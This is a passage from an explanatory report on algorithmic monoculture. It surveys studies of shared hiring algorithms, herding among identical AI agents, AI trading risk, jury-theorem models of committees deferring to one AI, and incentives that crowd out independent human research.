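This is because the people hired in the best arrangement fall into two groups in equilibrium. Some have already been hired by other firms when the firm that hires them in the best arrangement gets its turn, so their value still counts toward the equilibrium total. The others are still available. By switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, the firm could do at least as well, on average, as hiring them. Since it doesn't switch, its equilibrium hire must be worth at least as much on average. The equilibrium total is therefore at least as large as either group's value. One of the groups accounts for at least half of the best total,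 so the equilibrium total must be at least half of the best total.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind. Their theorem is weak support for this, since it allows a loss of up to half the value. They construct a case close to that limit, in which every firm uses a ranking that always identifies the best candidate but gives no information about the rest, so a runner-up who is almost as good usually goes unhired. The small losses in more ordinary examples support their conclusion better.

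A ranking that is biased against some candidates can violate the proviso. If the wrong order can be up to 25% more likely than the right one, the ceiling rises from 2 to about 2.6. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

### Whether a shared algorithm shuts people out

These results measure only the quality of the people hired. The more common complaint about monoculture is that every firm rejects some applicants for the same reason. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) mention the case of Kyle Behm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. After repeated rejections, Behm learned that the firms he had applied to all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

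Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper) argue that this objection doesn't hold in general. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the first firm's runner-up is the next firm's top remaining candidate. And separate algorithms can leave a highly rated candidate with no offer, if every firm ranks her second and each has a different favourite.

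Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm may exclude different people than separate algorithms would. If it ranked everyone in a social group at the bottom, it could leave them all without work, whereas separate algorithms with different biases might not. But separate algorithms can also happen to exclude a group that none of them ranks last. Hedden and Raghavan find neither case obviously more realistic, and add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single ranking determines who gets hired.

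Their argument works best for the labour market as a whole, where firms have a certain number of jobs to fill. It is weaker where nothing limits the number of rejections, as in their own example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor. The same would apply to websites that use a common tool to decide which users to ban, since no site has to have a set number of members. The argument is also little comfort to someone like Behm, because a fixed number of jobs does not justify the reason for his rejection.

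### What separate judgments add

Hedden and Raghavan do accept the objection that separate algorithms together contain more evidence, and so lead to better hiring if the shared algorithm is only about as accurate as each of them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same accuracy.

A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did better than either. But someone would still have to make those estimates, and if the firms' recruiters do it, each firm has to keep its recruiters at work, which defeats much of the purpose of buying an algorithm. Separate judgments also help less if they contain the same mistakes, and recruiters at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents.

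The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning over time. Suppose 1,000 people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, early bad luck can stop people from ever trying the better option again, much as in an information cascade. If separate groups keep their own records, each group has its own chance of avoiding this. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate records are to leave society wrong about which option is better.

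Firms that cannot get the top candidate have to try someone else, so hiring forces some experimentation. In simulations of hiring, separate algorithms still did better than a single one of equal quality. The problem may be milder in practice, because large platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some options that look second-best, and because a small share of users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough new evidence for everyone.

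### Two roads and fifty AI agents

Unlike the two firms in the hiring example, AI agents that compete for the same resource may not make the best choice available to them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. Everyone's trip therefore takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road.

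Fifty agents, all running on the same small GPT-5.4 model, played for 60 rounds and saw their own recent travel times. The researchers tried four versions of the daily traffic report, with ten runs of each.

| Traffic report | Typical trip |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
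| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

If each agent had chosen its road by tossing a coin, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes. Without a report, nearly all the agents left the slow road each morning and crowded the other one. With the warning, about 96% of them used the same road. Most explained that other drivers would switch to the empty road, so almost none of them switched. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The crowding was therefore not an equilibrium, but it persisted in all ten runs when the researchers extended them to 100 rounds.

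The size of the effect varied a lot between models. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, respectively. When GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step, its average trip under the warning was 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even when given only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. Reasoning reduced herding in the song experiment of Hashemi and colleagues, but it did not reliably do so here.

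People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes in twelve groups of 20, with or without the warning. That is close to what they would have averaged by tossing coins to choose a road. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it throughout the session, whereas the agents, which shared a model, had nearly identical habits. This variety probably helped the human groups, although the experiment does not isolate it as the cause. Giving agents different information also shortened trips. When 5 of 20 agents got the tip and warning and the rest saw yesterday's travel times, trips took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did.

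Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same roads in 24 more groups, and gave all of them the tip and the warning.

| Agents among 20 commuters | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 minutes | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 minutes | 44 | 80 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This brought the group average below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but with 15 agents, the agents bore all of the remaining delay. If they had been driving for clients, the clients would have borne it. People adapted without knowing how many of the others were AI. On average they guessed 63%, when the true share was 25%.

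The prompts told agents to consider how others might react to the same information, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip. The people-only and agent-only groups also played at different times and under different incentives, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the one between traffic reports.

### Prices and capacity limits

In many markets, unlike on the two roads, prices rise when too many people want the same thing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated such a market in a second study, *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. They had 50 AI agents choose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each company had limited capacity and raised its prices when it had to turn loads away.

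On the first day, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The agents then spread out, because full companies turned some away and others switched to cheaper companies without customer ratings as prices rose. The combined share of the three most popular companies fell by nearly half over the month, but stayed more than twice what random choice would produce. The adjustment cost the agents' clients money, as average prices rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit.

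Showing agents how much capacity each company had left worked much better than waiting for prices to rise. It cut the final concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' gains. Dividing the agents among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect, probably because all three models tended to favour the same company at first, but the study had only five runs and could have missed a modest benefit. The first-day crowding is close to a worst case because every agent had the same instructions apart from a stated priority such as low cost or reliability, while real firms would set up their agents in different ways.

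### What share prices reveal

Even investors who never use AI see the prices that result from AI users' trades. Shimao (2026) argues in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* that wider use of AI can make those prices more informative to some investors and less informative to others.

Suppose one investor visits a supplier and sees unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses AI to find a pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may trade profitably, but only the first brings a new fact to the market. If the first investor then starts using the AI too, it gives her some of the same information as her visit, so she trades less on what she saw.

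A numerical example shows when this happens. Suppose her clue and her reading of the public reports each have a precision of 1, and unforeseeable luck adds a variance of 1 to the share's payoff. The clue gets a weight of 1/2, and the remaining variance is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. In the standard model of a cautious investor, her trades respond to the clue in proportion to its weight divided by the remaining variance, here 0.33. If AI raises the precision of her reading to 4, the weight falls to 1/5 and the variance to 1.2, so the response falls to 0.17. She forecasts better, but half as much of her private information reaches the price through her trades. Without the unforeseeable luck, the smaller weight and the smaller variance would cancel, and her response would not change.

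The same trades carry the AI's analysis into the price, so people who couldn't have done the analysis can benefit from it. In Shimao's numerical market, the spread of advanced AI reduces the information that prices add to the best analysis of public data by about 13%, but increases the information they give an investor with limited tools by about 36%. The pattern was weaker in simulated markets with trained neural networks, where seeing the price became 6.8% less useful for an advanced forecaster and 12.4% more useful for a limited one.

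Adoption in this model also reduces the incentive for others to adopt. In the neural markets, the benefit of upgrading to the stronger AI fell by 44% as others adopted it, because prices already contained much of the information it would find. However, investors who kept their older models worsened the loss of private information when they retrained those models on the new prices.

Shimao's evidence from real markets supports one part of the argument, that prices are more useful to forecasters with weaker tools. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings reports from American companies, adding current market data, including the share price, reduced a simple model's forecast error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. The test does not show that AI trading has changed the information in prices.

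### Shared trading errors

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, ask whether AI trading makes crashes worse. They assume that AI systems share some of their errors, so a mistaken forecast leads many investors to sell at once. They also assume that falling prices damage the companies themselves, for example by making credit more expensive. The AI systems then learn from the damaged companies' figures, which is a case of the performative prediction described earlier.

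If a fraction r of each loss comes back as a further loss, the total is 1 + r + r² + ..., or 1/(1 − r) times the original. In the model,

r = φρβ/λ,

where φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ measures how similar their errors are, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to companies, and λ is the effect of trades on prices. Meng and Chen estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. If β is zero, r is zero too. Shared errors still make prices more volatile in that case, but the losses no longer multiply.

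Two further assumptions explain why investors might keep relying on AI. The first is that fund managers risk their jobs if they depart from what others do and perform worse, so they adopt AI partly because others have. The second is that their own judgment then deteriorates from lack of use, which makes it harder to stop using AI. With both assumptions, the model can jump suddenly from a varied market to a uniform one and stay there after the pressure eases. In a simulation with 500 institutions, AI use rose from 10% to about 40% over 20 simulated years, well short of uniformity.

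The model is much more developed than the evidence for these mechanisms. In the filings of large American investment managers, the average similarity between two portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. The increase is small, most of it came before investors had today's language models, and many other changes in investing could have contributed. Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI statistically, but their main method relies on the growing similarity of other managers' portfolios, which is close to what they want to explain. The detailed crash patterns in the paper come from the model because Meng and Chen had no minute-by-minute trading data. Their estimate of β also combines two effects, since prices can move ahead of company results because investors anticipate those results or because the price changes cause them. The figure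 of 18% to 54% is therefore best read as what would follow if the feedback were as strong as they assume.

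## Votes and committees advised by the same AI

The members of a jury, a hospital panel or a town council make one decision together and all want it to be right, whereas rival firms that get the same answer from an AI compete for whatever it recommends. Such groups vote because several people's combined judgment tends to be better than one person's. If all the members follow the same AI, the group can lose this advantage even when the AI is more accurate than any one of them.

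### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's accuracy then rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

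Say 15 councillors vote on whether a bridge is safe to reopen, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right 78.7% of the time. With 101 such councillors, it would be right 97.9% of the time.

Now suppose they all consult an AI that is right 70% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. A councillor deciding alone would do well to adopt that answer. But if all 15 adopt it, their votes only repeat what the AI said, so the council is right only 70% of the time.

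The council would do best to use the AI's answer and give it the right weight. Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds in favour of an option. A councillor's opinion multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the AI's answer by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the most accurate voting rule gives each source a weight of

weight = log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)).

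With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.405 for a councillor and 0.847 for the AI, so the AI should count for about as much as two councillors (2.09). If it had two votes of its own, it would decide the outcome only when the councillors split 8 to 7, and the council would be right 81.6% of the time. When every councillor follows the AI's advice, it in effect casts all 15 votes. It would have to be right 99.8% of the time to justify that much weight.

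If councillors can only obey the AI or ignore it, a group of 15 should obey it when it is right more than 78.7% of the time. For a group of 101, the threshold is 97.9%. An AI that is right 90% of the time is therefore a better guide than the votes of 15 councillors, but a worse one than the votes of 101.

### When only some votes follow the AI

Real voters would sometimes follow the AI and sometimes their own judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard model of this, introduced by Boland, Proschan and Tong. Each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes independently. The table applies the model to the councillors, with the AI as the opinion leader.

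| Chance that a councillor copies the AI | Accuracy of 15 councillors | Accuracy of 101 councillors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 78.7% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| 25% | 76.9% | 74.7% |
| 50% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A little copying makes the small council more accurate, because it gives the AI's advice roughly the weight its accuracy justifies. Copying lowers the large council's accuracy much more than the small one's, and at 25% copying the large council is already the less accurate of the two.

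The reason is a threshold that Goodin and Spiekermann identified in a later version of the model. When the AI is wrong, a councillor votes correctly only if she doesn't copy it and her own judgment is right. The probability of this is 0.6 × (1 − π), which falls below one half once π exceeds 1/6. A very large electorate is almost always right if π is below 1/6, but above that it is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, and adding voters makes this more certain.

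Such a dependence would be hard to notice in the votes themselves. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², so a π of 1/6 gives a correlation of only 1/36, or about 0.03. By comparison, people who consulted an assistant in the puzzle experiment described earlier followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

### Why sensible members may defer too much

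*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) models the problem as a game. Each of n committee members has a private signal that is right with probability p. They all see the same expert opinion, which is right with a higher probability, q. They vote at the same time without talking to each other, and everyone wants the majority to be right.

A member's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split, so she should vote as if they were. If everyone else votes on their own signal, a tie means those signals cancel out, leaving her with her own signal and the expert's. The expert's is more accurate, so when the two conflict she does better by voting with the expert. Voting only on one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, although it might serve the committee well.

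Everyone votes with the expert in what Kawamura and Vlaseros call the obedient equilibrium. No single member can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. The committee is exactly as accurate as the expert, however many members it has.

A better equilibrium lies between these two. Suppose members whose evidence contradicts the expert stick to their own evidence with probability β and defer otherwise. If the other members' votes then tie, some of the votes on the expert's side come from members who deferred, so more than half of the others' private signals must point against the expert. This makes a member more willing to trust her own contrary evidence.

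To find the right β, note that each member votes correctly with probability R = 1 − β(1 − p) if the expert is right and W = βp if the expert is wrong. A member whose signal contradicts the expert's does equally well either way when

q(1 − p) × [R(1 − R)]^((n − 1)/2) = (1 − q)p × [W(1 − W)]^((n − 1)/2).

The left side is proportional to the chance that the expert is right, the member's own signal is wrong and the other members' votes are tied. The right side is proportional to the chance that the expert is wrong, the member's signal is right and the other votes are tied. With p = 0.65 and q = 0.70, β is 93.8% for a committee of 7 and 97.5% for a committee of 15, so members should hardly ever defer to the expert.

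Kawamura and Vlaseros prove that no other strategy that all members share makes the committee more accurate. With these signals, though, this strategy is only slightly more accurate than ignoring the expert. It raises accuracy from 80.0% to 80.3% with 7 members and from 88.7% to 88.8% with 15. In the obedient equilibrium, accuracy falls to 70%.

If the expert is much better than the members, the mixed equilibrium disappears and obedience is the best strategy the members can share. This happens when q is above 92.2% for a committee of 7, or above 99.3% for a committee of 15.

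### What committees did in the laboratory

Kawamura and Vlaseros ran this game at the University of Edinburgh with the same signal accuracies. Participants voted on which of two boxes held a prize, and they knew exactly how accurate both signals were. They played 60 rounds with the same committee. After each round, they saw where the prize had been and how the votes had split. Other committees played without the expert signal.

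| | 7 members | 15 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members who followed their own evidence when it contradicted the expert | 35% | 31% |
| The same share in the efficient equilibrium | 94% | 97% |
| Majorities that sided with the expert | 98% | 100% |
| Decisions that were right, with the expert | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Decisions that were right, without the expert | 70.0% | 82.8% |

In the large committees, the expert signal lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. In the small ones, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because members without an expert often voted against their own evidence for no good reason. If they had always followed that evidence, they would have been right 79.7% of the time. Sixty rounds of feedback barely reduced members' deference to the expert.

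The obedient equilibrium can't fully explain this behaviour. Enough people voted independently to make a tie possible, and a member who understood how the others were voting would have done best to follow her own evidence. People also didn't follow the shared signal just because it was shared. When it was right only 60% of the time, making it less accurate than their own evidence, they followed their own evidence in 82% of the cases where the two conflicted.

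A questionnaire points to a simpler explanation. The researchers asked 135 participants in groups of 15 how a computer should cast all their votes. It could follow each person's private signal, which was right 65% of the time and would make the majority right 88.7% of the time, or it could follow a public signal that was right 70% of the time. About 6 in 10 chose the public signal. They seem to have compared 70% with 65% and overlooked how much more accurate 15 private signals are together.

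Participants who understood the value of pooling deferred to the public signal less often, but they still did so in more than half of the cases where it conflicted with their own information. When the public signal was right 70% of the time, only 29% of them expected most other members to prefer pooling. Someone who expects the majority to follow the signal has little reason to vote against it, since her vote will probably make no difference.

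Presenting the same information less prominently also changed how members voted. In another version, the researchers explained at the start that the computer put the prize in the blue box 70% of the time, then showed only the private signal on the voting screen. Members followed their own evidence in 60% of conflicts, about twice as often as before, although 92% of majorities still sided with the more likely box.

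### Handing over the vote

Some people may prefer to let a better-informed voter decide for them. Under liquid democracy, a system that the Swedish and German Pirate parties have used for some internal decisions, people can choose on each issue whether to vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else. In *Liquid Democracy*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2024) prove that some delegation can improve on ordinary majority voting if the least informed voters are close to guessing. But every delegated vote removes one independent judgment, so delegation should be rare.

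In one of their settings, a group of 15 includes three known experts who are each right 70% of the time. The other 12 voters are right between 50% and 70% of the time, and each knows her own accuracy. In equilibrium, only voters who are right less than about 53% of the time should delegate to an expert. Someone who is right 55% of the time should vote, even though each expert is more likely to be right than she is. Delegating in this way would raise the group's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.3%. If people delegate too readily, the largest possible loss in accuracy is more than six times the largest possible gain.

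Mooers and colleagues ran this game with 150 participants, in groups of 15 and in groups of 5 with one expert. People delegated two to three times as often as they would in equilibrium, and their groups were right less often than under ordinary majority voting. When non-experts could abstain instead of delegating, they did so about as often as they should in theory, and their groups did about as well as under majority voting. Unlike delegation, which adds only to the experts' influence, abstention raises the influence of everyone who still votes.

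A second experiment removed the exact percentages. 550 people online watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. The designated experts were those who had scored in the top fifth over the previous 40 attempts. Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and it produced fewer correct decisions than majority voting in groups of 5, 15 and 125.

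Here people also overrated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they estimated their own accuracy well (58% against an actual 59%) but put the experts' accuracy at 71% when it was 63%. On the harder version, they put the experts' accuracy at 70% when it was 59%. Mooers and colleagues suggest that people ignored the role of luck. Some of the top scorers had been lucky and fell back toward the average on their next attempts.

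Delegation can also fail when people pass their votes to others they know. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a proof by Kahng and colleagues that such delegation cannot guarantee better results than direct voting, because a few people may end up with most of the votes. Karge proposes that voters instead learn from feedback how reliable they are and abstain unless they are confident. This spreads influence among everyone who still votes, but it depends on feedback that many voters never get.

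### From human experts to AI

The expert in the voting game can be any source, human or not, whose answer everybody sees and is more accurate than each member's own evidence. A popular AI could fit this description better than most human experts, because separate committees and whole electorates can consult it on the same question.

The delegation results suggest that a single AI is a harder case than a group of human experts. In the game of Mooers and colleagues, universal delegation is an equilibrium with one expert but not with three, because three experts sometimes disagree and a fairly well-informed voter can then help to decide the result. A million voters who consult copies of one model are in the one-expert case if the copies all give the same answer. Adding other models helps only to a limited extent, since *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) finds that different models often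 make the same mistakes.

Other features of the experiments apply less well to real votes advised by an AI. Kawamura and Vlaseros chose an expert who was only slightly better than the members, so that obeying the expert would make the committee less accurate. On a technical question, an AI may be far more accurate than a layperson, and a small committee could then be right to obey it. Participants were also given their private evidence, whereas real voters have to decide whether to look for any.

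Real committees also benefit less from voting than the jury theorem predicts, because people share misconceptions. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. When the researchers grouped their answers into committees, majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. They would have been right 75.6% of the time if people's errors had been independent. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) likewise found that majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61.1%. When combining judgments adds this little, an AI doesn't have to be much better than one person to beat the group.

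An AI can also give each member a different answer, whereas the expert signal in the laboratory was fixed before anyone voted. If a councillor tells the AI about a crack she noticed in the bridge, its answer may take the crack into account, and following the AI then preserves some of her private evidence. If the AI just agrees with whatever she suspects, her vote adds no more information than it would have without the AI.

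### Groups that use AI

In several medical studies, doctors who used the same AI agreed with each other more. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* measures agreement with kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With AI, pathologists' agreement with each other rose from 0.616 to 0.736, while their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose only from 0.675 to 0.73. People who become more accurate also agree with each other more, but the larger rise in mutual agreement suggests that the pathologists also came to share some of the AI's errors, though it doesn't prove this.

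*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found a similar increase, from 0.52 to 0.74, among radiologists who looked for fractures in children with brittle bones. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76, which gives an idea of how many correct judgments would be lost if radiologists always deferred to it.

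A shared tool does not always have this effect. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, agreement among six radiologists was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. Each radiologist gave almost the same scores in both conditions, so the AI had little influence on their scoring.

In *Tool and Trainer?*, AI help made people's errors less alike. On the study's measure of common errors, people without AI scored 47.1 and people who used it while diagnosing scored 25.7. The AI users were also more accurate individually and gained more from majority voting, probably because the AI corrected mistakes that many of them would otherwise have shared. This is the case described at the start of the report, where people's errors are already so correlated that a shared adviser improves even the group's result.

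Discussion may also limit deference to the AI. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students who worked alone with a simulated AI and to six teams of four who shared one. The AI was right on 13 puzzles. It improved the results of both individuals and teams, but the teams relied on it less, and talking to teammates helped more than the AI did. Six teams are too few to estimate the size of these effects. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied teams that used an algorithm in real cases. The algorithm improved the fairness of decisions more in larger teams, but the researchers could not detect any gain in efficiency from team size.

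A group can also collect human judgments before anyone sees the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding a single AI to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. In that arrangement, the AI's answer is one opinion among several and does not influence the others.

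In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared giving people an AI's advice with having the AI judge cases independently. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This amounts to a majority vote of three, with the third vote taken only when needed. The researchers simulated the procedure using existing data from ten sets of tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In all ten sets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

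People in these tasks were too reluctant to take advice, unlike those in the committee and puzzle experiments, so the gain did not come from curbing excessive deference. When the AI's answer was right but differed from someone's first judgment, people switched to it only 34% of the time. An independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such disagreements. People may have been reluctant to switch because many were experienced doctors with firm views.

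The procedure takes extra labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the task. It also relies on people having useful judgments to add. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51% of the time. Because the AI gets one vote out of three, the procedure can also underuse a very good AI. If each person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure is right 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

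More importantly for a widely shared AI, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. This happened because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI and rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If many hospitals adopted the procedure with the same model, they would get more diagnoses right in total but would also be more likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

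## Why people stop doing their own research

Outside the laboratory, someone has to gather evidence before a committee can vote on it, by reading the documents, ordering the test or calling the supplier. An AI's answer can make that work seem not worth doing. Economists call it crowding out when people do less of their own research because someone else's answer is available.

### How a free answer can make a decision worse

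Suppose a school governor has to choose between two boilers. If she guessed, she would have a 50% chance of being right. An afternoon of research would raise that to 75%. Choosing correctly is worth £100 to her, and she values her afternoon at £15. The extra 25 percentage points are worth £25 to her, which is more than £15, so she does the research.

Suppose she now has an AI that is right 65% of the time. She would trust her research if it contradicted the AI, so doing the research would still make her right 75% of the time. But that gain of 10 points is worth only £10 to her, less than the £15 of effort it takes, so she skips the research. She is £5 better off than before, because she gives up £10 of accuracy and saves £15 of effort. The school is worse off because she is now less likely to choose the right boiler. If the right boiler saves it £5,000, it loses £500 on average.

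The AI does this damage if it is right between 60% and 75% of the time. She would still do the research if the AI were less accurate than that, and a more accurate AI would be right more often than her research anyway.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the general condition. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right after working on the question herself. She gains γ if the final answer is right, loses β if it is wrong, and pays an effort cost λ if she does the work. Her expected payoffs are

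accept the AI's answer: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

work it out herself: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

She does at least as well by accepting if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

For the governor, γ + β is £100 and λ is £15, so she accepts any answer that is at least 60% likely to be right, although she would be right 75% of the time on her own. She would do this even if she knew both percentages exactly.

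Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but the word fits only if the governor has less at stake in the choice than everyone affected has in total. If the boiler mattered only to her, an afternoon of research would take more effort than it was worth, and she would be right to skip it. The problem is an externality, because she does all the work and the school gets most of the benefit. If the difference between a right and a wrong choice were worth £1,000 to her, she would accept the AI's answer only if it was at least 73.5% likely to be right.

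### Paying for independent work

One remedy is to pay people a bonus for correct answers they work out themselves. In the model, a bonus of λ/P_H removes the distortion. For the governor, the bonus would be £20. She would receive it 75% of the time, which would cover her £15 on average.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's label and confidence for each photograph, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves from 16 categories. A third could earn no bonus, a third could earn one on every photograph, and a third only on those where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum total pay was the same for everyone.

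| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a correct label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra if the person chose it independently | none | 3p | 6p |
| AI labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Photographs labelled | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct labels | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct labels where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

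The bonuses plainly made people accept fewer of the AI's labels, but it is much less clear that they improved the results. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, but these amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus looks most promising on the photographs where people tend to beat the AI. But it also slowed people down, so they produced roughly one fewer correct label in the five minutes than people without a bonus.

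Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to answer for themselves and then giving the AI's label. The rate of such answers was 17% without a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with the universal one. Some of these answers must reflect honest agreement with the AI, but several participants said they had copied its label to get the bonus.

When a group shares one AI, the targeted bonus directs independent work to the cases where the AI's answer is most likely to be wrong. It doesn't protect against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. People accepted 45% of the AI's labels when no bonus was available and 10% when one was.

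### Shareholders and their advisers

Economists have studied crowding out most closely in shareholder votes. Pension funds and other large investors own shares in thousands of companies, which ask them to vote every year on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Few investors can research every proposal, so many buy voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. Two of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control about 90% of the market, according to *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (Adams, 2026).

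Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), a law firm's review of votes at American companies, found that voting outcomes differed sharply depending on what the proxy adviser ISS had recommended. This doesn't show how many votes the advice changed, since investors and ISS may have reached the same view from the same facts. But some investors do seem to follow the advice automatically. Brian Daly, a division director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, said in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that many investors treat an adviser's recommendations as default votes, which take effort to override.

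Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, ask whether such advice leads to better votes. Their model assumes that the advice is honest and that shareholders all want the same thing, so any harm in the model must have a cause other than conflicts among shareholders or the slanted recommendations that critics often allege.

A worked example in the working-paper version, Malenko and Malenko's *Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), has 35 shareholders with equal stakes voting on a proposal that is as likely to be good as bad. In dollar terms, each gains $1 million if a good proposal passes and loses $1 million if a bad one does, and each can pay $15,000 to do research that is right 65% of the time. A shareholder who does no research and buys no advice votes at random.

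As in the committee game, a shareholder's research matters only if the other 34 votes split evenly. In equilibrium without an adviser, that happens about 10% of the time. Research then raises her chance of casting the correct deciding vote from 50% to 65%, so it is worth 0.10 × 0.15 × $1 million, or $15,000, to her, which is exactly what it costs. Her research also gains the other 34 shareholders a total of $510,000, but she has no reason to count that. As a result, only 44.5% of shareholders do research, and the vote is right about 79% of the time. If they all did research, it would be right about 97% of the time.

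Now an adviser offers a recommendation that is right 75% of the time. The adviser makes the most profit by charging just under $16,000, and about a fifth of shareholders buy. Because the buyers all vote the same way, a shareholder finds the other votes evenly split only 6.4% of the time. Research is worth about $9,600 to a shareholder but still costs $15,000, so nobody does any.

| | Do research | Follow the adviser | Vote is right |
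| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adviser | 44.5% | 0% | 79% |
| Adviser right 75% of the time, sold for profit | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Adviser always right, sold for profit | 0% | 17% | 84.5% |
| Adviser right 75% of the time, almost free | 0% | almost 100% | 75% |

Even a perfect adviser helps little because it earns more by charging a few shareholders a high fee than by charging all of them a low one, so most shareholders still vote uninformed. With these numbers, an adviser that sets its own fee improves the vote only if it is right more than 92% of the time. If research cost half as much, shareholders without an adviser would do enough of it that even a perfect adviser would not improve the vote.

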